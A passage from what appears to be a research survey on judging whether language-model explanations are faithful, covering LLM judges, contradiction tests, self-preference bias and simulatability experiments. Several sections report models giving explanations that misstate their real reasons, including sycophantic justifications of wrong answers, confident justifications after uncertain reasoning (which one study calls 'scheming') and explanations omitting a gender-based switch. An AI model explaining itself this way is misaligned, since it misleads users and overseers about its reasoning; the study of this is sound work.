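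This limits the judge's accuracy, however intelligent it is. If drawers were the real cause in 70% of such cases, the judge could do no better than call every explanation faithful and be right 70% of the time. In other cases, it can do better by noticing that an explanation cites a word that isn't in the question or supports a different answer. It may also know something about how language models behave in general. To learn more about this particular model, it needs evidence from outside the text, such as the model's answers to edited questions.

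In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) decided against using ordinary judges for self-explanations because they thought such judges mainly assess the surface quality of the text.

### A faithfulness score from 0 to 10

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) used a judge of this kind in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*. Their method, DST, finds the words that best fit a model's internal state at each layer and links them into a map of how the answer took shape. They compared DST with nine other methods on questions where a small cue settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. In one, the speaker is in a forest and sees a trunk, and the model has to say whether the trunk is part of a car. The researchers turned each method's output into a short written explanation, which a language model scored.

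The rubric gives up to four points for citing the evidence that the model "likely used", up to four for "mechanistic plausibility", and up to two for being specific and free of contradictions. The average scores across four small models, rescaled to 0–1, were 0.71 for DST, 0.59 for causal tracing (which measures the effect of changing the model's internal values), and 0.25 for LIME. These scores can't be read as measurements of faithfulness, because four of the ten points reward a plausible mechanism. LIME produces a list of words, which doesn't describe any mechanism, so it was always likely to score badly.

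In one of the paper's own examples, the judge penalised an explanation that may well have given the true cause of the model's answer. The prompt says that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra, then asks whether the capital of Chad is named Canberra. The model answered "No". The explanation cited real-world geography, and the judge gave it 2.15 out of 10 because it ignored the premise in the prompt. But a model that had ignored the premise and relied on real-world geography would also answer "No". Both the answer and the reason given for it were bad, and the judge seems to have marked the explanation down for the bad reason. Human raters gave it 3.30, so they apparently did the same.

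According to the main text, the judge also received the correct answer, although the printed prompt has no place for it. Knowing the correct answer helps a judge spot a mistake but not find its cause, and the reference answers in datasets are sometimes wrong. In one of *FaithLM*'s examples, the question is why the tickets for a film sold out. The target model chose "It was opening day for the movie", which is marked wrong, while the answer marked right is that the film had received poor reviews.

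Bhatia and colleagues validated their metric in several ways:

- Five language models, told to act as expert human annotators, scored 100 explanations. They agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their average correlated at 0.92 with the metric.
- DST's explanations correlated at 0.89 in meaning with the target model's own chain of thought.
- The score fell when the researchers deliberately damaged a good explanation.
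- A small, informal human study gave similar scores.

The agreement among the five models shows that language models apply the rubric in much the same way, but it would be just as high if they were all biased towards the same kind of explanation. The match with the chain of thought is weaker evidence still, because a method like DST is meant to help determine whether a model's own account can be trusted. None of these checks used a case where the cause was known.

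### How well do judges find errors that are on the page?

A fairer test of how well a judge reads is a task where the text contains everything it needs, as in Zaman and Srivastava's work on planted hints. The experiment had already established whether the hint changed the answer, so the judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, only had to decide whether the chain of thought stated that the hint had influenced the answer. Searching for the words of the hint isn't enough, because a model may repeat a hint in order to reject it. The judge agreed with human annotations in 80% of cases.

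An error rate of one in five matters when the judge is used to estimate a rate. If models acknowledge a hint 25% of the time, and the judge is wrong about a fifth of both the acknowledgements and the omissions, the measured rate will be 35%. Zaman and Srivastava were less concerned about acknowledgements the judge wrongly detected, because their argument was about the cases it classed as unfaithful. They also checked that acknowledgements the judge missed did not change the overall trends.

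Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted the errors themselves. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step from the middle so that it no longer followed. Three judges then did two tasks. In one, they saw the solution up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one. Each judge also did both tasks on the original, correct solutions:

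| Judge | One step: errors caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors reported | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The evaluators raised false alarms on whole solutions worryingly often. If one solution in ten contained a faulty step, only about 21% of the solutions flagged by o4-mini, the best of the three, would actually have one. When a solution did contain an error, o4-mini identified the right step only 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 55.8%.

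The judges did worse at noticing what was missing. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the average score was still around 3. To get reference scores, they gave GPT-4.1 the full solution and the deleted steps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges under test, so the comparison may favour it, but regardless of the reference scores, a 3 looks too high for a solution missing most of its middle steps.

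This test measures whether the steps follow logically, not what caused the answer, so a perfect judge would flag an accurate report of bad reasoning. The results are only indirect evidence about faithfulness, but if judges struggle to find errors in the text they are given, there is little reason to trust them when the relevant fact is hidden inside another model. The judges date from 2025, and newer models may well read more carefully, but careful reading would not reveal that hidden fact.

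*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) aims more directly at faithfulness. It collects chains of thought from four models in four domains, with expert labels for which ones are unfaithful and why, and compares judges against methods that edit the reasoning or use the target model's output probabilities. Expert labels are a better standard than other language models' opinions. But to the extent that the experts worked from the text, they had the same limited evidence as any other reader, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly could share their mistakes about what caused the model's answer.

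### When one model does every job

Dhaini and colleagues replaced the judge with tests, but had the same model write the explanations, edit them and answer the questions about them, in separate sessions. They compared two measures on four models and six datasets. One comes from an existing framework called LExT and averages three scores:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation, then says whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them.
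- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The score is 1 if it then changes its own answer.
- The model names the five words that mattered most. With these words removed, it should say that it no longer has enough information.

An off-topic explanation can get full marks on the first of these. For example, "Mints strike coins from metal" yields the question "What do mints strike coins from?", which the sentence answers. The second has the same weakness as the contradiction test when a model follows instructions closely, because the prompt tells the model to base its answer on the rewritten explanation.

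The other measure adapts a test by Madsen and colleagues. The model edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the explanation passes if the edited version produces that answer. The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations, even though this test is similar to the rewriting test in LExT.

That figure is hard to interpret because the LExT scores have no natural pass mark. Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. If a share $s$ of explanations pass the editing test, the rate of conflict must be at least $|s - 0.25|$, and if the two measures were completely unrelated it would be

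$$0.25(1-s) + 0.75s = 0.25 + 0.5s$$

The two measures would conflict half the time if $s = 0.5$ and they were unrelated, or if $s = 0.75$ and every explanation in LExT's top quarter also passed the editing test. A conflict rate of one half is therefore consistent with anything from no relationship to the closest one the pass marks allow. Correlating the editing test with the raw LExT scores would be more informative.

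The choice of measure still had practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 6 percentage points lower with examples chosen by the LExT measure than with randomly selected ones, and 41 points lower with examples chosen by the editing test.

It is also doubtful whether either measure scored explanations of the model's own answers. The model had answered the example questions incorrectly, and in the main experiments it explained the correct answers instead of its own. Such explanations may be useful in a prompt, but they can't faithfully explain the model's mistakes.

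Using one model throughout would be less worrying if models applied the same standards when writing and evaluating. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether they do, using 491 concepts from medicine, finance and general knowledge and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model followed an instruction to produce something and later judged whether its own output met that instruction. For example, it wrote a correct answer with a deliberately wrong reason, and then had to recognise the reason as wrong.

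The models averaged 0.66 when asked for a right answer with a right reason and 0.58 when asked for a right answer with a wrong reason, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When asked for a right answer with an incomplete reason, they did no better than chance (−0.08). This fits the finding that judges give high marks to solutions with missing steps.

More consistent models were not more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the consistency scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that a 0.1 increase in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The evidence is fairly thin, because there were only ten models and the association holds only between them (*p* = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict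 mistakes on that concept. A model that tends to say yes to everything would also look consistent, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency. But a model with a firm misconception will apply it both when it writes an explanation and when it checks it, so its approval is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

### Do judges prefer their own model's text?

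A model may also be biased towards its own writing when evaluating it. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite two 2024 studies, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues, in which language models systematically favoured their own output or familiar writing styles. These studies concerned evaluation in general, so the size of the effect on judgements of faithfulness is an open question.

FaithLM was exposed to this bias in part of its comparison with human explanations, because GPT-3.5 was both an explainer and one of the evaluators. The risk is smaller than with a quality score, because GPT-3.5 was asked to compare an explanation with a human text, not to choose the better one. The two inference models, which wrote none of the explanations, are also a useful check.

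Measuring self-preference takes at least two judges, because a model might rate its own explanations highly for the good reason that they are better. Let $S_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $i$ gives to explanations written by model $j$. The self-preference of models A and B together is

$$(S_{AA} - S_{AB}) - (S_{BA} - S_{BB})$$

If A scores its own explanations 8 and B's 6, while B scores both sets 7, the result is 2. Any difference in quality that both judges recognise cancels out. Researchers could run this on most of the experiments above with little extra work, since they would only need to rescore the explanations they already have.

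The usual remedy for self-preference is to choose a judge from a different company. This should reduce it, but Mancoridis and Hitzig also cite work that found highly correlated mistakes across leading models. If the explainer and the judge share the assumption that people put coins in desks because desks have drawers, the judge will accept that explanation even if a different company trained the judge.

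## Why are some explanations off-topic or contrary to the answer?

Some explanations fail more visibly than by giving a plausible but false cause. An *off-topic explanation* is unrelated to the question or to the answer given. An *answer-opposing explanation* argues for a different answer from the one it should explain. A contradicting statement can look like either of these, but an evaluator agent writes it on purpose, to test an explanation. Here is one of each for the answer "desk" to the question about carrying coins:

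| Text | What it is |
|---|---|
| Mints strike coins from metal. | Off-topic explanation |
| A purse is made for carrying coins. | Answer-opposing explanation |
| Desks have nowhere to keep coins. | Contradicting statement, testing the explanation that desks have drawers |

The lines about the purse and about desks having nowhere to keep coins both count against "desk", but the first opposes the answer, while the second is a contradicting statement, which opposes an explanation. If an explanation of "desk" argues for a purse, its contradicting statement will say that purses are no good for coins, which supports "desk". The target model should then keep its answer, so the explanation scores 0. Denying a fact about mints shouldn't change the answer either, so the contradiction test tends to penalise both off-topic and contrary explanations.

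The agent can also write a contradicting statement that is unrelated to the explanation. This flaw in the test lowers the score of an explanation that may be good.

### When the explainer prefers another answer

FaithLM's explanation of the answer "desk" begins with drawers, then adds that "a purse is the most practical option for carrying coins". The prompt printed in *FaithLM* includes the question and the target model's answer but not the correct answer, so the preference for a purse must have come from the explainer. The prompt also has instructions to explain the answer whether it is right or wrong and not to suggest a better one, so the explainer broke an explicit instruction.

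This example shows that an explainer's own view of a question can affect its explanation of another model's answer, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers could have the explainer answer each question before it sees the target model's answer. If the explainer's own view is a common cause, explanations that oppose the target model's answer should be concentrated on questions where the two models disagree.

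An explanation can criticise an answer without opposing it in this sense. In FaithLM's electricity example, the explanation is that the target model wrongly associated testing electricity with fire. This calls the answer a mistake but also gives a cause for it, as an accurate account of an error may have to. The sentence about the purse, by contrast, gives no cause for "desk".

More often, models defend whatever answer the prompt contains. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave models questions with answers and asked for explanations. The models justified the answers most of the time. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 explain random wrong answers, then used those explanations as worked examples in its prompts. It scored 59.4% on a set of medical exam questions, against 59.6% with explanations of the right answers. Since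 the wrong answers were chosen at random, the explanations could not describe how the model reached them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right, and suggest that sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) is one source of misleading explanations. Making a wrong answer look right is the opposite of what happened with the sentence about the purse. Which of the two happens may depend on how obvious the better answer is, but none of these experiments tested that.

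### Guessing at the reasons

An explainer that sees only a question and the target model's answer has to guess at the reasons for that answer. FaithLM's examples reflect this in phrases such as "may have predicted" and "likely selected". The guess will usually fit the answer if the answer is sensible. But if the target model chose "desk" because of its position in the list, there is no good reason for the explainer to find, and it may justify a different answer instead. This would account for the coins explanation, but it is a conjecture.

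A model may also be guessing when it explains its own answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports how six frontier models explained their own wrong judgements about an author's age. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model. In one explanation, it acknowledged that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Yet it was also the model most influenced by that bias. The paper concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as an account of how the model reached its judgement.

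That contrast alone doesn't support the conclusion. If DeepSeek V4 relied on stereotypes more than the other models and also mentioned them more often, its explanations may have been accurate. An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily prevent the error, especially here, where the model couldn't learn from its explanations in earlier sessions. To show that the mentions of stereotypes were uninformative, a study would have to test whether they appear just as often when stereotypes didn't influence the answer.

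### Early evidence of inconsistency

The first studies of mismatched explanations used much weaker models. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictory pairs of explanations from a model that decided whether one sentence follows from another. The model wrote an explanation first, and a separate network then chose the answer from the explanation alone.

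The researchers reversed each explanation, for example by deleting the word "not", then used another network to write a new sentence that might lead the target model to produce the reversed version. One text described a man snowboarding in midair. The model classified "A guy is outside in the snow" as following from this text and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." It classified "The guy is outside" as contradicting the same text and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

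The search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items, 540 of them distinct. The success rate was about 4.5% after allowing for unrealistic sentences. The researchers found no contradictions when they looked by hand.

Each snowboarding explanation supports the answer that came with it. Camburu and colleagues point out that two inconsistent explanations can both be faithful, because a model may rely on a fact in one case and on its opposite in another. In their model, the network that chose the answer saw only the explanation, so the false claim about snowboarding did lead to the wrong answer.

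*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) distinguishes an explanation's *factuality*, whether it agrees with the text in the question, from its *consistency*, whether the answer follows from it. In one example, InstructGPT correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

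Their synthetic task used short puzzles, such as finding who spends time with a student in a list of made-up people. A program could check every explanation:

| Model | Consistent, explanation first | Consistent, answer first | Factual, explanation first | Factual, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3 | 64.8% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| InstructGPT | 64.8% | 95.2% | 72.8% | 51.6% |
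| text-davinci-002 | 85.2% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 83.2% |

When the answer came first, all four models wrote explanations that were more consistent with it but got more facts wrong. This trade-off is partly built into the puzzles, because the true facts lead to the right answer, so an explanation of a wrong answer must either misstate the facts or fail to support the answer. The models mostly misstated the facts when the answer came first. On questions from real encyclopedia text, however, InstructGPT's explanations were less consistent with its answers when the answer came first (82.0%, compared with 91.2% when the explanation came first).

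The inconsistent explanations are not all answer-opposing. Some may simply fail to establish any answer, which puts them closer to off-topic.

### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, often followed by a shorter explanation for the user and then an answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) checked whether these parts agree in 12 open-weight reasoning models on seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 labelled each part with the answer it supported. An output passed if every part supported the same answer, or if a later part identified what was wrong with an earlier one. Mismatches were comparatively rare in ordinary outputs.

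Explanations that were off-topic or contradicted the answer became common when the researchers inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. They counted a model as faithful on a question if its outputs passed both with and without the insertion and the insertion had some effect. By this standard, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful, mostly because parts of the output after the insertion contradicted each other. Some models abandoned the flawed argument at once without saying why. Others, including several Qwen models, more often became inconsistent later, between the reasoning and the explanation or answer. Han and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for an unexplained switch to another answer, where the reasoning supports one answer and the conclusion gives another.

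The experiment shows that a flawed argument in the reasoning can cause this mismatch. It doesn't show how often users encounter the mismatch, because the models did not write the flawed arguments themselves.

Reinforcement learning may contribute to the problem. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions trained on worked examples with versions that had further reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers and proper formatting. The share of faithful cases fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. A reward that ignores whether the reasoning supports the answer does little to correct a mismatch between them. This explanation fits the results, but the comparison covered only two families.

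In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues looked for cases where a reasoning model's working-out reached one answer and its final output gave another. In one example, the reasoning reached 70 and the final answer was 777. The mismatch rate was above 30% for the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters. However, they calculated it only from questions on which a model had already changed its answer between settings, so the rate across all questions could be much lower. They also found models that expressed uncertainty or said they were guessing in their reasoning, then gave the user a confident justification. They describe such behaviour as "scheming", but a very small model can lose track of its own answer without intending to deceive.

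A simple mistake can also produce an explanation that contradicts the answer. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes case studies in which models were asked how A relates to B but worked out how B relates to A. They then swapped the names in the final answer without reversing the relation. For example, a model asked how Anna's height compares with Ben's might correctly work out that Ben is taller than Anna, then answer that Anna is taller than Ben.

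Frontier models can also give contradictory answers between requests. Mancoridis and Hitzig had models rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, then answer their own version. After correction for chance, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 out of 1, with a standard error of 0.16. The task doesn't involve explaining an answer, but it shows that a capable model may contradict a conclusion it reached one request earlier.

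### Opposition that a reader would miss

An explanation can work against an answer without mentioning another one. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measured this for Llama 2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 on the task of deciding whether hotel and product reviews were genuine. Their score compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the explanation:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

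Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the model's answer, $\neg a$ the opposite answer and $e$ the explanation. A negative score means that the explanation makes the model less confident in its own answer.

Mistral judged one hotel review genuine partly because the reviewer recommended another hotel. Mistral's explanations often cite such comparisons as signs of a *fake* review, and this explanation scored −2.7, but few readers would notice anything wrong with it. GPT-4 cited positive language as a reason for calling a review genuine and also as a reason for calling it fake. Such an explanation is on topic and doesn't oppose the answer, but it fits either verdict.

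Depending on the model, between 62% and 86% of explanations scored below zero, but the share that argued for the other answer is probably smaller. The researchers had trained the models to classify reviews, which may have made the models very confident. If adding an explanation to the prompt lowers a model's confidence from 99% to 97%, the score is about −1.1, even though the model still strongly favours its answer. The extra text alone could cause such a fall.

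Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review, and on hotel reviews even Mistral's highest-scoring ones averaged −2.1. It would be strange if 80 attempts usually failed to produce one supportive explanation, so this result makes it more likely that part of the fall in score has nothing to do with the explanation. Scoring neutral text of the same length would show how large that part is.

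### A search with the wrong description of its score

An optimiser can also lead an explainer to write off-topic or contrary explanations. FaithLM's prompt for rewriting an explanation wrongly describes the scores as measures of relevance, whereas the prompt for its other loop correctly describes them as "flipping answer rates".

Wrongly describing a draft that scores 0 as irrelevant could do harm when a target model ignores a contradicting statement. Suppose the model chose "desk" because of its drawers, and keeps that answer when a hint says that desks have none. The draft about drawers scores 0. The explainer then reads that its relevant draft was irrelevant and that it should write something new that scores higher. Changing the subject is a reasonable response, and up to 20 rounds of this could lead it far from the real cause.

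This is a conjecture, since *FaithLM* doesn't compare the two descriptions. Running the loop with each description and counting the off-topic explanations would test it.

The search can also keep an irrelevant or opposing sentence, because a single claim can be enough for an explanation to pass. *FaithLM* presents the coins explanation as a product of the optimisation, so the search evidently left such a sentence in it.

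### When the contradicting statement misses

*FaithLM* checks its contradicting statements on 100 randomly sampled cases from ECQA and COPA. Two natural language inference models and GPT-3.5 classified each statement as similar in meaning to the explanation, opposite to it or unrelated. At best, the inference models classified 86% of the statements as opposite on ECQA and 82% on COPA, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way for a sample of 100.

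The remaining statements matter because they can lower the contradiction score. If a share $u$ of the statements is unrelated to the explanation, the measured score is

$$S_{\text{measured}} = (1-u)\,S_{\text{true}} + u\,b$$

where $S_{\text{true}}$ is the score with proper contradictions and $b$ is how often an unrelated statement changes the answer. If 20% of the statements are unrelated and never change the answer, a true rate of 90% appears as 0.8 × 90% = 72%. No explainer could score above 80% with one attempt per question.

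Bad statements lower the scores of self-explanations more than FaithLM's, because a self-explanation gets only one attempt while FaithLM gets several rounds. If 14% of the self-explanations' statements on the medical questions were unrelated and had no effect, their true score would be about 0.81 instead of 0.70, and FaithLM's lead would shrink from 26 points to 15. The 14% is only illustrative, because *FaithLM* didn't check the statements for medical questions, and some of the failures on ECQA may have been "similar" rather than "unrelated".

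The FaithLM researchers also concluded from GPT-3.5's classifications that self-explanations contain more unfaithful information than FaithLM's explanations do. They suggested that this may make the agent more likely to write unrelated contradictions.

This inference is weak because a classifier given only two texts can't identify which explanations are faithful. An unfaithful sentence is also no harder to contradict than a faithful one. For example, "Mints strike coins from metal" has an obvious opposite, even though it explains nothing about "desk". Length, hedging and the number of separate claims seem more likely to cause problems, since the agent must write a single opposite for the whole explanation.

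Selection could also explain the difference. FaithLM's search stops when a contradicting statement changes the answer, and a proper contradiction is more likely to do this than an unrelated sentence. Its final explanations will therefore tend to be paired with good contradictions, whether or not they are more faithful. If self-explanations do get worse contradictions, their lower scores partly reflect the agent's mistakes, which weakens FaithLM's main comparison.

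### How to catch each fault

A single check can find most off-topic and answer-opposing explanations. A program hides the target model's answer, and an evaluator agent picks the option that the explanation supports, or "none". If the hidden answer is "desk", a reply of "purse" shows that the explanation opposes the answer, while "none" suggests that it is off-topic or too vague to support any option. Many explanations begin by restating the answer, so the program should remove that part first. It should also have each sentence checked separately, because a sentence about drawers, which supports "desk", could mask another that supports "purse".

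Agents seem to do this job well. In Han and colleagues' experiments, o3's labels matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.952 over about a thousand decisions. The agent should still be a different model from the explainer, because models judge their own work inconsistently.

Zhao and colleagues checked explanations without an agent by putting each one back into the prompt and discarding it if the model no longer gave the intended answer. This works well for choosing worked examples, but discarding explanations would distort a study of faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a bad answer, such as "'Desk' was the fourth option", may fail the check because the model changes its answer to "purse" when it sees the explanation. Researchers should instead count and examine the failures, along with any replies of "none", since a true cause can look off-topic.

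The agent that writes contradicting statements should see the question and options as well as the explanation. A classifier can then check whether each statement opposes the explanation and whether it rejects the answer outright, as FaithLM's statement about purses did. People should check a sample of the classifier's labels. If a statement fails, the agent should write another, under the same rule for every method. These checks and replacements must be finished before the target model answers again, because replacing only the statements that failed to change the answer gives the explanation extra attempts at the test.

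## Which explanations best help an observer predict the model?

Someone who knows the real reason for a model's answer should be better at predicting how the model will answer similar questions. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer make these predictions. In the most direct comparison so far, reasoning that a model wrote before its answer helped most, followed by a key sentence that an attribution method picked out. Self-explanations written after the answer helped much less. However, explanations by other models help almost as much as a model's own, so most of the benefit doesn't come from information about the particular model.

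### From the original question to new ones

An observer can often guess a model's answer from the question alone, so a test of simulatability needs a baseline. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model as the observer and compared its accuracy with and without the explanation. They estimated that about 85% of human explanations for one set of commonsense questions revealed the answer, as "You would put them in a desk" does. They therefore measured the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that revealed the answer and those that didn't, then averaged the two results. On the commonsense questions, human explanations scored 14.7 points and their best model's explanations scored 10.3.

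They also trained models to write explanations that raised the observer's accuracy without revealing the answer, an early form of optimised explanation. This training achieved little, and with the more stable of two training methods, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant.

Asking the observer about the original answer can also fail to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Zaman and Srivastava edited one model to take Berlin for the capital of France and another to take London. Both models denied that the capital was Paris, so the faithful and the unfaithful explanation both led to "No". This may be why simulatability did no better than chance in their grading. The two explanations would lead to different answers to a new question, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?"

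In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used new questions of this kind. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it gave the opposite answer. Chen and colleagues defined an explanation's *precision* as the share of new questions on which the model answers as the explanation implies. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's precision was 84% for explanations given after the answer and 81% for chains of thought.

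The test can detect a bad explanation. When the researchers made models explain answers the models had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). But precision has no baseline, so it doesn't show how many of the answers an observer would have predicted without the explanation.

### The normalised gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined new questions with a baseline. An observer sees the original question, the target model's answer and a new question. It predicts the answer to the new question once without the explanation and once with it. An observer that is already accurate has little room to improve, so they divide the gain by the room available:

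$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observer's accuracy. Suppose the observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations reduce its mistakes from 30 to 21, so the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. An improvement from 90 to 93 would also be a gain of 30%. The gain is 100% if the observer predicts every answer correctly with explanations, and negative if the explanations make its predictions worse.

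The study covered 18 target models and seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. Six datasets consist of records about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The target model has to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The new question in each pair is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as observers, and these are their average results for some of the target models:

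| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The gain was positive for all 18 models, and the table includes the lowest and the highest. Very small models had the lowest gains, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better. The subject mattered more than size, with an average gain of 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%).

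No explanation could have reached a gain of 100%, because the target models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimate that an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

Better observers also gained less from the explanations. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as an observer rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%.

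### When every observer is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the target model. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

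Both models' choices fit a rule of sparing the women, but neither explanation mentioned this rule. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have produced either switch. But both models made the same switch on the same question, which is some evidence that gender mattered.

The name "highly misleading" is a little strong for the whole group, because the definition requires five wrong predictions with the explanation even if no observer was right without it. In some of these cases, the question may have been hard and the explanation made no difference, or the target model may have given an unusual answer by chance. Counting only cases where the explanation turned correct predictions into wrong ones would isolate the harm.

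### Explanations by other models that gave the same answer

Any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family:

| Family of the target model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference |
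|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Self-explanations improved observers' predictions more than other models' explanations did in every family, and each difference was statistically significant. The differences were small, however, with other models' explanations producing 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations. Observers got roughly 28% of predictions wrong without an explanation, so the 4.3-point advantage of self-explanations in the GPT-5 family amounts to about 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred.

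Other models' explanations may help observers so much partly because they correct the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. When a target model kept its answer on the new question, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time. With the target model's own explanation, this fell to 12–20%. An argument for the original answer usually still applies to a nearly identical record, so it encourages the observer to predict the same answer, whether or not the argument was the target model's real reason.

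Self-explanations sometimes contain information that another model's explanation lacks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. The new question described an employee who had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude again predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

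### Does this show privileged self-knowledge?

Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of *privileged self-knowledge*, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. They point out that the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce hidden reasoning before answering, so access to such reasoning can't fully explain it.

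But the other models in this experiment were each explaining their own answer, which happened to match the target's, rather than trying to explain the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5's account of the employee may have explained Claude well. The experiment therefore shows that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them, but not that an outsider who had studied the target's answers would explain the target worse than it explains itself.

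An optimised explainer would be such an outsider. Researchers could record the target model's answers to 200 other employee records, fit a LIME-style linear model or a small decision tree to them, and give observers the resulting rule as a sentence. This explainer would have a strong advantage because it would be fitted to almost exactly what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues note that their test resembles the objectives of LIME and SHAP, but they compared self-explanations only with explanations from other language models. Their result can't be extended to optimised explainers without an experiment like this.

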